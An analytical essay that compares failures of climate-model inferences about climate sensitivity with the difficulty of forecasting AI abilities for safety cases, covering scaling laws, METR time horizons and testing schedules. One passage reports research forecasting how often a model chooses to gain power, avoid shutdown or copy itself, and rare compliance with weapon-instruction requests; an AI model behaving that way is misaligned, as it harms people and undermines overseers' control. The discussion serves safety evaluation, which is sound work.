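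Critics who say climate scientists excuse too much have a reasonable case on several points. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that many mismatches have persisted through successive generations of models. It is also generous to call a trend of the wrong size a "partial success". The label is fair when the purpose is to show that humans are changing the climate, but the design of a sea wall or reservoir depends on the size of the change, and Simpson and colleagues themselves count the error as a discrepancy for such quantitative predictions. Scientists have also offered five explanations for the fast warming of the simulated tropical atmosphere without saying how much each contributes, so they have not yet shown that the models' response to greenhouse gases is sound.

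These criticisms weaken regional plans much more than they weaken the conclusion that greenhouse gases warm the planet. They also apply to the people who distribute the models' results. Winsberg and colleagues argue that modellers have a duty to say which purposes a model is good enough for, and that those who use its results share the responsibility. For the Great Lakes, nobody had done this in a form planners could use. Briley's team of climate scientists needed more than two years just to find out which models included the lakes.

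## When did a climate-model failure undermine a reassuring conclusion?

Scientists had used climate models to argue that very high climate sensitivity was unlikely, but the argument turned out to depend on the pattern of warming in the tropical Pacific, which the models get wrong.

Nobody can measure equilibrium climate sensitivity directly, because that would mean doubling the carbon dioxide in the air and waiting until the oceans stopped warming. High values matter most for safety. In *Future Global Climate*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), Lee, Marotzke and colleagues write that if warming exceeded the range they think very likely, it would end the century well above 2 °C instead of well below it, even in a low-emissions scenario.

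### How recent warming seemed to limit future warming

Models that warm quickly after about 1980 usually have a high climate sensitivity. Earth warmed more slowly than many of them, so a high sensitivity looked unlikely. This inference is an emergent constraint, the method Parker describes.

Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) first reproduced the argument in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints*. They used 59 models from CMIP5 and CMIP6, the fifth and sixth rounds of an international project in which modelling centres run the same experiments, and fitted a line relating each model's warming rate from 1981 to 2014 to its sensitivity. The Earth's surface warmed by 0.18 °C per decade over those years, which corresponds on the fitted line to a sensitivity of 2.7 °C, with a range of 1.5 to 3.9 °C. A model with a sensitivity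 above 5 °C therefore looked unreliable for projecting future warming.

Scientists had a good reason to use only recent decades. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, another chapter of the IPCC report, by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, explains that the models' total warming since 1850 is not correlated with their sensitivity, partly because many models combine a high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling, as Kiehl had found. Aerosol cooling changed much less after the 1970s, so it was less able to hide a high sensitivity. The argument also gave similar answers with CMIP5 and CMIP6, which made it look robust.

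According to Armour and colleagues, an inference like this must meet two conditions. The correlation must have a sound physical explanation, because a search through enough model features will find some that correlate with sensitivity by chance. The models must also not share a bias in the relation between the two quantities, because a line fitted to them would contain the same bias. The argument from recent warming met the first condition but failed the second. The agreement between CMIP5 and CMIP6 could not reveal this, because both generations have the same bias.

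### The wrong pattern in the Pacific

Along the equator, the Pacific is warm in the west and cool in the east, where cold water rises from below. Most models predict that greenhouse gases should have warmed the east more than the west over the last few decades, reducing the contrast. Instead, the contrast grew. Simpson and colleagues compared 495 simulations with the observed trend from 1979 to 2023. Only one matched the central estimate of the trend, and only 20 exceeded even the lowest estimate consistent with the data. Most models also predict that the Southern Ocean should have warmed, but its surface cooled slightly.

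The same average warming can lead the planet to lose a large or small amount of heat, depending on which part of the ocean warms. Low clouds over the cool eastern Pacific reflect sunlight. When the water beneath them warms, the clouds tend to thin, so the ocean absorbs more sunlight and warms further. In the western Pacific, by contrast, air rises to great heights and spreads heat through the tropical upper atmosphere, from which it escapes easily to space.

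### Why the error matters for sensitivity

Armour and colleagues use the standard equation for the Earth's energy balance. With the sign of λ reversed to make it a positive number, it is

N = F − λT.

F is the forcing, the energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. T is the warming so far. λ is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. N is the energy left over, most of which heats the oceans.

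Warming stops when N reaches zero, which happens when T = F ÷ λ. Doubling carbon dioxide raises F by about 4 watts per square metre, so a planet would eventually warm by 2 °C if λ is 2 and by 4 °C if λ is 1.

Until then, the oceans take up heat roughly in proportion to the warming, so N is about κT, where κ measures how readily they do so. Putting κT in place of N gives T = F ÷ (κ + λ), and the rate of warming is

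dT/dt = (dF/dt) ÷ (κ + λ).

The correlation arises because a planet that loses little heat per degree of warming warms faster now and further in the end. In repeated runs of eight models, Armour and colleagues found that the equation accounts for 83% of the variation in recent warming rates, mostly because of differences in λ.

The argument assumes that λ in recent decades is about the same as λ in the long run. That holds in the models because their oceans warm in a similar pattern in both periods. If the real pattern changes in the future, λ will change too. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that forcing rises by 0.45 watts per square metre per decade and κ is 0.5.

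| Planet | λ now | λ later | Warming per decade now | Eventual warming after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 0.18 °C | 2 °C |
| High sensitivity, with the Pacific pattern in the models | 1 | 1 | 0.30 °C | 4 °C |
| High sensitivity, with the observed Pacific pattern | 2 | 1 | 0.18 °C | 4 °C |

An observed rate of 0.18 °C shows that sensitivity is low only if λ stays the same. The planet in the last row also warms at that rate, but its eventual warming is twice as large.

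This can also happen in a full climate model. Forster and colleagues describe one, GFDL-CM4, with a sensitivity of 5.0 °C. When researchers estimated its sensitivity only from the simulated warming since the nineteenth century, as if observing a real planet, they got 1.8 °C.

The models got the trend in the Pacific contrast wrong. This failure of a neighbouring prediction was direct evidence against the shared assumption that the models have the right pattern of recent warming. Armour and colleagues found that the models warm too fast partly because they put the warming in the wrong places. The excess warming is therefore a poor reason to expect a low sensitivity, although critics such as Christy took it as a sign that the models are too sensitive.

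### Testing the explanation

Armour and colleagues tested this explanation by running the atmospheres of the eight models with observed sea temperatures, instead of letting each model calculate its own. They then calculated the "effective" sensitivity, the eventual warming if λ kept its value from 1981 to 2014. It averaged 2.1 °C, close to an independent estimate of 2.0 °C from measurements of the Earth's energy balance. The result stayed about the same for the three models with low sensitivity but fell substantially for the other five, although their atmospheric physics was the same.

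In these runs the sea temperatures are fixed in advance, so Armour and colleagues had to calculate how fast the models would warm by themselves. They estimated that with the observed pattern, the eight models would have warmed more slowly by an average of 0.05 to 0.09 °C per decade, depending on the method. All eight would then have come close to the observed rate. The correlation between recent warming and sensitivity, on which the inference had depended, almost disappeared.

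They also examined simulations in which a complete model, CESM1-CAM5, calculates its own sea temperatures. In one set, researchers pushed the model's winds around Antarctica towards the observed winds. In another, they added meltwater from the Antarctic ice sheet, which the standard simulations leave out. Both changes brought the pattern of warming closer to the observed one and slowed the planet's warming. The meltwater slowed it more, because the ocean also absorbed more heat.

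This is good evidence for the explanation, but it comes from one model. Armour and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether models with a sensitivity above about 4 °C can produce the observed pattern when they calculate their own sea temperatures. If they can't, the pattern might be evidence against a high sensitivity, which would restore part of the reassurance. But some studies suggest that models with stronger cloud feedbacks, and therefore higher sensitivity, may better reproduce the cooling in the east.

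The Pacific also does not explain everything. Simpson and colleagues confirm that the globe tends to warm more in simulations where the eastern Pacific warms more. But the real planet warmed more than this relation suggests, given how little the eastern Pacific warmed.

### What was left of the upper limit

The failure weakened the case against high sensitivity much more than the case against low sensitivity, because sensitivity is calculated by dividing by λ. If λ later falls by 0.5, a sensitivity of 2 °C rises to 2.7 °C, but one of 4 °C rises to 8 °C. Forster and colleagues found the same imbalance when they estimated sensitivity from the warming since the nineteenth century. With a constant λ, they got 2.5 °C, with a range of 1.6 to 4.8 °C. Allowing for a future fall in λ of between 0 and 1 raised the estimate to 3.5 °C and the upper limit to 13.8 °C, but the lower limit only to 1.7 °C.

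In 2021 the IPCC concluded that climate sensitivity is probably about 3 °C, likely between 2.5 and 4 °C, and very likely (a 90% chance) between 2 and 5 °C. It combined four lines of evidence, one of which, emergent constraints, included the argument from recent warming.

| Line of evidence | Central estimate | Value with about a 5% chance of being too low |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of clouds and other processes | 3.4 °C | 7.7 °C |
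| Warming since the nineteenth century | 2.5 to 3.5 °C | no upper limit given |
| Climates of the distant past | 3.3 to 3.4 °C | 8 °C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4 to 3.3 °C | 5 °C |
| All four combined | 3 °C | 5 °C |

Only the emergent constraints on their own gave an upper limit as low as 5 °C. If the IPCC's limit had depended on them alone, the error in the Pacific would have removed most of the support for that limit.

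A 2020 review by Steven Sherwood and colleagues also supported the reassuring conclusion, without using emergent constraints based on recent warming. It combined evidence from physical processes, historical warming and past climates. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) gives the review's 90% range for climate sensitivity as 2.2 to 4.9 °C. The upper limit is lower than any in the first three rows of the table because a high sensitivity has to fit all the evidence at once. Suppose a sensitivity above 5 °C starts with a 25% chance, and two independent lines of evidence are each three times as likely if the sensitivity is lower. The odds fall from 1 to 3 to 1 to 27, a chance of under 4%. This calculation would be too optimistic if the same error affected both lines.

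Armour and colleagues say their result leaves the range in Sherwood's review unchanged, and that the review may now be the best support for an upper limit of 5 °C. But anyone who had counted recent warming as evidence beyond the review should give up the extra confidence. The IPCC had partly prepared for this. Forster and colleagues, who include Armour, had judged it more likely than not that the estimates from recent warming were too low, though they had no measurement of the bias. They widened the range from emergent constraints for such reasons and gave the 5 °C limit only "medium confidence".

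The estimate of the transient climate response is less secure. This response is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled but the oceans are still catching up, and it is a better guide to warming this century than the eventual warming is. The IPCC put it at 1.2 to 2.4 °C, and Armour and colleagues point out that the upper end of this range relied more heavily on recent warming.

### What to do with the hot models

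The IPCC also had to decide how to treat the models that seemed too sensitive, which people began to call "hot models". The highest sensitivity in CMIP5 was about 4.6 °C. In the RealClimate post *#NotAllModels*, Gavin Schmidt (2021) counted eight of 50 CMIP6 models above 5 °C.

Most of the hot models came from respected centres, including the British Hadley Centre and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, and simulated today's climate very well. Forster and colleagues trace some of the high values to improvements in how the models represent clouds containing both ice and liquid water. So the IPCC could not dismiss the models as crude or careless.

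Earlier IPCC reports had mostly weighted every model equally. In 2021 the IPCC stopped doing this for global temperature and instead adjusted the models' projections to fit observed warming and the separate evidence on sensitivity. Carbon Brief reports that the resulting projections for 2100 are 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average of the CMIP6 models, depending on the emissions scenario. For most other quantities, Lee and colleagues still relied mainly on the CMIP6 results. Their range for future rainfall over land, for example, uses all the available models.

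The IPCC had a practical reason for treating global temperature and regional rainfall differently, since its method produced only a global average temperature. There was also a scientific reason, because a model that warms too much may still be right about other things. For example, the risk of drought in south-western North America is highly uncertain, but this has little to do with climate sensitivity. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* finds this reasoning about adequacy for purpose in the scientists' decisions.

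A reader of Schmidt's post objected, asking why scientists trust the hot models for maps of rainfall if they distrust them for conflicting with evidence from past climates.

In a 2022 *Nature* article, which they summarised for Carbon Brief, Zeke Hausfather and four colleagues, including Schmidt, recommended comparing models at the same amount of warming instead of in the same year. If a hot model reaches 2 °C in 2040 and a cooler one in 2055, researchers would compare the hot model's rainfall in 2040 with the cooler model's rainfall in 2055. It then matters much less that the hot model warms too quickly. Planners still need a separate estimate of when the planet will reach 2 °C, and the speed of warming can itself affect rainfall at that temperature.

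For studies that need projections for specific dates, Hausfather and colleagues advised using only models with a transient response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C, the IPCC's likely range. This excludes about 40% of the CMIP6 models, whereas selecting by equilibrium sensitivity would exclude 60%. They wanted to keep the hot models for other work, because there is still a more than 5% chance that the true sensitivity is above 5 °C, and these models are well suited to studying that danger. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) also defends their value for studying what would happen if sensitivity is very high.

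Armour's result makes this advice harder to follow with confidence. The range that Hausfather and colleagues use to select models depends heavily on recent warming. If the pattern in the Pacific has been slowing warming, a model that matches the recent rate but gets the pattern wrong may project too little future warming. A hot model that fails the test might have passed with the right pattern. Passing is also weak evidence if modellers aimed for it, and Schmidt notes that the developers of one hot model, CESM2, used the historical temperature trend as a tuning target.

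Selecting models in this way doesn't correct the Pacific error either, since nearly all models have it, whatever their sensitivity. Comparing them at 2 °C of warming has the same limitation, because it removes differences in how much the planet has warmed but not errors in where the warming occurs. Every model's map of rainfall around the Pacific could therefore be wrong.

There is still reason to give the hot models less weight in a central forecast. Forster and colleagues report that the few hot models that had simulated the last ice age or warm periods in the distant past gave temperatures outside the range that geological evidence supports. Such slow changes are a better test because the temporary pattern of recent decades does not affect them, although reconstructions of past temperatures have large uncertainties. But this evidence can't justify leaving the hot models out of a safety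 assessment, which has to consider how much warming is possible as well as how much is likely.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Scientists still disagree about why the models get the Pacific wrong. If the observed trend were a rare natural fluctuation, the models' response to greenhouse gases might be sound. Two studies in 2020 seemed to support this explanation, because they found that the observed trend fell within the range of the simulations.

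Seager, Henderson and Cane (2022), in *Persistent Discrepancies between Observed and Modeled Trends in the Tropical Pacific*, argued that natural fluctuations were extremely unlikely to explain the discrepancies. They compared 511 simulations with five sets of observations, looking at the contrasts between the equator and the water to its north and south, and between east and west. No simulation matched the size of the changes in two of the data sets, and only a handful matched the other three.

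They think greenhouse gases caused the trend. Cold water rising in the eastern Pacific slows the warming there but not in the west. The growing temperature difference strengthens the trade winds, which bring cold water closer to the surface in the east and slow its warming further. In the models, the air over the eastern Pacific is too humid and the winds are too weak, which makes the surface there too sensitive to greenhouse gases.

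More recent work has mostly strengthened the case against a purely natural explanation. Seager, Sugiura and colleagues (2025) reported in a presentation to the US National Academies, *Tropical Pacific zonal SST gradient trends are outside the range of CMIP6*, that none of 14 models, each run many times, reproduced any trend of 30 years or longer that ended in the last decade. Planton, Vialard and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends*, allowed for the possibility that the models produce too few extreme natural swings. Even then, only about 5% of simulations reproduced the observed strengthening of the contrast.

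Both explanations may be partly right. Wills and DiNezio (2026), in *Pacific Warming Pattern Discrepancy Linked to Spurious Rainband in Climate Models*, link the error to a band of rain south of the equator that many models simulate but that does not exist. Models in which this fault is smaller have stronger natural swings, and their response to human influence looks more like the observations.

In February 2026 a model called ICON reproduced the observed pattern for the first time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle*. Sarah Kang and colleagues ran it with a grid of 5 kilometres in the ocean and 10 kilometres in the atmosphere, fine enough to simulate ocean eddies, which are swirling currents a few tens of kilometres across that carry heat towards Antarctica. As the air warmed, the eddies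 carried less heat and part of the Southern Ocean cooled. The cooling spread north through the ocean and the atmosphere, the trade winds strengthened, and more low clouds formed over the eastern Pacific and reflected sunlight. Kang's team has yet to work out which features of the model made the difference and what they imply for projections.

Even a correct explanation of the present pattern might not settle how much warming to expect, because the pattern may not last. Armour and colleagues calculate that if it continues through this century, the effective sensitivity will stay near 2 °C and warming will be near the lower end of the IPCC's projections. If the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean begin to catch up, warming will speed up, and with a high sensitivity it could go beyond the upper end. Most models predict that they will catch up, and evidence from past climates supports this. The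 Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Researchers Identify Three Phases of Climate Change in the Tropical Pacific* describes model experiments in which greenhouse gases cause the present pattern and later end it. After an early phase of random fluctuations, the tropical Pacific warms more slowly than its surroundings, as it has in recent decades, and the east later warms more than the west.

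## Can a safety case rest on scaling laws that mispredict particular abilities?

Climate scientists know the equation for the planet's energy balance, so they could work out why recent warming was a poor guide to future warming. Researchers who forecast the abilities of AI models have no comparable theory, only scaling laws, which are curves that have fitted past models well. Lourie and colleagues warn that each group has to check such curves in its own setting until researchers better understand why they hold.

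The usual scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Suppose E, the part that never shrinks, is 1.7, the other two terms are 0.2 each, and both exponents are 0.3. If the developer makes both N and D ten times larger, those two terms each shrink by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2, and the loss falls from 2.1 to 1.9. Another tenfold increase brings it down to 1.8.

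A safety case needs a forecast of what a model will be able to do. Its author may want to claim that the next model won't have a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. Or the author may want to show that the developer tests its models often enough that none can cross a dangerous threshold between tests. The formula predicts only loss, so both claims need a further step from loss to ability.

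### Why a good loss forecast may not carry over

Suppose breaking into the network takes 100 steps, and one failed step ruins the attempt. If the model succeeds at each step with probability 0.99, it completes the whole attack 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.98, it does so 13% of the time. A forecast that puts the success rate per step one percentage point too low would therefore understate the chance of a complete attack by a factor of almost three.

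A model that succeeds at each step of a 100-step attack with probability 0.95 looks harmless, because it completes the attack only 0.6% of the time. If the next model fails a quarter as often at each step, it completes the attack 28% of the time. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true relation is less simple. Anyone who knew the exact success rate at each step could still forecast performance on a long task, but small errors in that rate lead to large errors in the forecast.

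Even the result on a single question can be hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to the probability a model assigns to wrong answers. Suppose a question has two options. A small model gives the right one a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options, so it picks the right answer. A larger model gives them 4% and 6%. Its probability for the right answer is twice as high, so its loss on that answer is lower, but it picks the wrong one.

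Schaeffer and colleagues gave five families of models twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' scores correlated with the computing power used to train them. When they scored models by the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, about 90% of the questions on one science test had a correlation above 0.75. That figure fell to about 40% when they used the right answer's share of the probability among the available options. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

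The largest of these models had 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and answering a multiple-choice question is unlike doing a long piece of work. But the explanation should apply wherever success depends on how a model ranks a few alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues think forecasters might do better if they also predicted the probabilities of the wrong answers.

### How often do ability forecasts fail?

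In the study by Lourie and colleagues, performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of 46 tasks. The other 28 departed from this pattern in several ways, with different consequences for safety. On some tasks, larger models did worse. If a developer had predicted improvement in a dangerous ability, that error would be harmless. On others, performance improved little or not at all among small models, then rose suddenly at a larger size. A forecaster who had only the small models' results would extend a flat line and conclude that the ability was out of reach.

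Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly minor choices can change the forecast, such as which text researchers use to measure loss. On a test of questions asked in conversation, which of two training collections produced better-looking models depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on computer code. Of ten tasks that two research groups had both used, three followed different trends in the two sets of results. In one of the three, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

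The figure of 18 in 46 comes from established academic tests, not tests of dangerous abilities, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulty. It is still a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about how an ability will scale. Even if the true share of predictable tasks were twice as high, a developer who picked an ability at random would have about a one in five chance of relying on a curve that doesn't fit.

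Some newer methods predict particular abilities better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network on the records of earlier models instead of using a fixed formula. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard type of curve. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

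This is a success, and an error of two points is small for many engineering decisions, but it may matter for a long task. If a developer forecast 0.97 for each of the 100 steps and the true figure was 0.99, the expected success rate would be 5% instead of 37%. The error for a single ability can also be much larger than the average, and a safety case may depend on that ability.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also reports an encouraging finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same training data and the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they divide text into tokens. When the training data is the same, predicting ability from loss is much safer than Lourie's figures suggest. But a developer who improves the training data for the next model no longer meets that condition.

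Developers also keep training a model after it has learned to predict text, for example by rewarding correct solutions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which this later training often brought out hidden abilities, so that models built with similar computing power performed very differently. The basic scaling law covers only the initial training, so a developer could predict the loss perfectly and still be surprised by what the finished model can do.

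### Forecasting rare behaviour

A safety case may instead concern an existing model that misbehaves very rarely. The model might refuse all of the thousand dangerous requests in a test and still comply with one in a million, and a popular model can receive billions of requests a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a scaling law for this problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues measured the probability that the model would comply with each request, which is often tiny but above zero. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests.

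If p is the highest success probability expected among n requests, the scaling law says that −log₁₀ p shrinks as a power of n. For example, suppose the most effective of 100 requests works once in 10⁸ attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in n, it will be 2 for 10,000 requests and 1 for 100,000. The most effective of 100,000 requests would then work one time in ten, even though the developer might never have seen a success in the small test.

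Jones and colleagues had a mathematical reason to expect this pattern, whereas most forecasts of abilities have no such support. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, allows only three types of pattern under fairly general conditions, and theirs is one of them.

They tested the law on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been much further out. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole range of probabilities instead of the extreme end.

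The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They asked it multiple-choice questions while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job. In the cases that matter most, no prompt in the small sample had made the model prefer the harmful option. For these cases, forecasts of the highest probability of the harmful choice under any prompt in the larger set were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. When the true probability is near one half, an error of that size can change whether the model is predicted to prefer the harmful option.

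A model can also be dangerous when no single request is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when forecasting from 1,000 requests.

Their method gives some support to a safety case's claim about the same model under the same kind of use. They assume that later requests will come from the same mix as the test requests, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may find new uses for a model. They checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the sample size. A forecast for billions of requests goes much further, and nobody has the data to check it.

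### How long does a safety buffer last?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures ability in units that are easier to use in a safety case than loss. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original study, in March 2025, found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

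Suppose a developer in early 2025 has a model with a time horizon of one hour and thinks that danger begins at four hours. Reaching four hours takes two doublings, or 14 months at the original rate of one doubling every seven months, so yearly tests seem frequent enough. If the time horizon instead doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches four hours in about seven months, and a model could be past the threshold for nearly five months before the next test.

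| Estimated doubling time | How long a fourfold buffer lasts | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 14 months | 3.3 times |
| 131 days (since 2023, as estimated in January 2026) | 8.6 months | 6.9 times |
| 89 days (since 2024, as estimated in January 2026) | 5.9 months | 17 times |
| 3.6 months (as estimated in November 2026) | 7.2 months | 10 times |

METR estimated in January 2026 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. If time horizons had doubled every seven months, as the earlier trend implied, the figure for Opus 4.5 would have been about 146 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.5 ranges from 170 to 729 minutes, so even its low end is above the trend.

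The four doubling times in the table differ partly because progress sped up and partly because METR changed its tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, switched to different testing software and re-estimated only some of the earlier models. The doubling time since 2023 then came out at 131 days instead of 165. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

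A similar change appears in an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Individual tests usually become too easy within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many of them on one scale. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, while models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. Someone who extended the slower trend from September 2024 would have predicted a best score of about 143 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

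The faster line was also too slow. At 14 points a year, the best model in early November 2026 should have scored about 168. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 and beaten the earlier trend. The line would have reached that score about five months later. This miss was much smaller than the first, and one model is weak evidence of another change in pace, but both predictions of capability were too low.

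Forecasters who know these trends well have had trouble predicting them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. She no longer found her forecast plausible and now guessed more than 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. Such forecasts are difficult to check when the tests keep changing, and because these tasks differ, the figures don't show whether Cotra's first guess was better than her second.

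Forecasts can also overestimate progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that time horizons might have reached eight hours by August 2025. But progress had been only somewhat faster than before, without very large jumps.

### What do loss and a dangerous ability share?

A model that can break into networks has to predict text and code well, so the loss forecast and the ability forecast both assume that a larger training run will produce a better general model. If the next model's loss were far from the forecast, its developer would have good reason to doubt the ability forecast too.

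More often, the loss forecast is right and the forecast of some ability is wrong. The error then lies in the inference from loss to ability, for example in its assumptions about later training, how people use the model, or how success on small steps adds up to success on a long task. A forecast of the model's ability to attack networks depends on all of these assumptions. A good record of predicting loss cannot support this inference, because loss forecasts don't use it. Failed forecasts of other abilities are better evidence of how reliable the inference is, especially if they concerned similar tasks and the developer used the same method.

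The similarity between tasks matters because progress has been uneven. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically and developers can easily reward correct ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that score highest on Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

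A forecast of a model's research judgement based on its programming scores would therefore have been too high. For a safety case, overestimating an ability is the safer error. This gives little reassurance about network attacks, though. A computer can check whether an intrusion has worked, so a model's skill at intrusion may improve as fast as its programming, and a forecast based on an average over many abilities would then underestimate it.

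### How wide is the margin?

The physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air exaggerated each source of energy to get an upper bound. AI developers could try something similar by assuming the fastest growth anyone has measured. But no physical law limits how much an improved training method can add, and the slower trend in Epoch's index did not indicate that reasoning models were coming. How cautious an assumed growth rate is therefore depends on the judgment of whoever chooses it.

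The buffer also has to cover errors in measuring the present model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. If the estimates of task length were all off in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, a fourfold buffer shrinks to a factor of 1.7. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the buffer then lasts less than three months instead of seven.

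For the strongest models, the uncertainty can be larger than the buffer. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer with a threshold at 48 hours, four times the estimate, could not rule out that the model was already above it. Cotra explains that the tasks had become too easy to tell such models apart.

A fourfold buffer may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer's model manages 5-minute tasks and the threshold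 is 20 minutes, the fourfold buffer gives almost no protection.

A 50% success rate may also be the wrong threshold for danger, because a criminal who can try repeatedly can succeed with a much lower rate. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. A safety case should consider all 14, even though a company that wants dependable software would focus on the four.

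### Are aggregate trends reliable enough?

People who trust the broad trends can reasonably reply that the failures mostly concern single tasks. Gadre and colleagues, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, found that results on individual tests were hard to predict but that combining dozens of them gave clearer trends. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average. ErnestScribbler's recalculation supports this view, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, even though the time horizons changed much more. METR's own revision left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. Serious attacks also need many skills at once, so an aggregate may be closer to the dangerous ability than any single test.

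This reply is largely convincing about past progress. Anyone who used METR's data in 2025 to predict that models would soon do much longer tasks was right. But recalculating the same results can show only that the trend doesn't depend on the method of analysis, not that it will continue, and the rate did change. ErnestScribbler also mentions a possible bias that the available data could not reveal. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the true doubling time could be different.

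An average can also hide a large change in the ability that matters. If nine abilities improve by 5 points and a tenth, attacking networks, improves by 55, the average rises by only 10. A chatbot developer may care about the average, but a safety case about network attacks depends on the tenth ability.

### Planning tests and ruling out abilities

A developer can still use trends to decide when to test. Each test replaces the forecast with a measurement, so errors build up only until the next test. Suppose the developer expects the time horizon to double every 7 months, but it actually doubles every 3.6. After three months without a test, the time horizon will be 1.3 times what the developer expected, and after two years it will be more than nine times.

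The tests have to be frequent enough for a faster trend than the current one. If the developer allows for doubling times half as long as the latest estimate, a fourfold buffer requires a test every 3.6 months. The developer can also require a test whenever it adopts a new training method, even if none is due, since a new method caused the largest break in Epoch's index. This schedule still assumes that abilities grow without sudden jumps. For an ability that stays flat in small models and then rises, the developer could instead test for the separate skills it requires, which may improve earlier.

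Trends are also useful for choosing which abilities to test first and deciding how soon stronger security will be needed. In these uses, a forecast that is too high wastes some money, and the next test can correct one that is too low if the buffer is wide enough.

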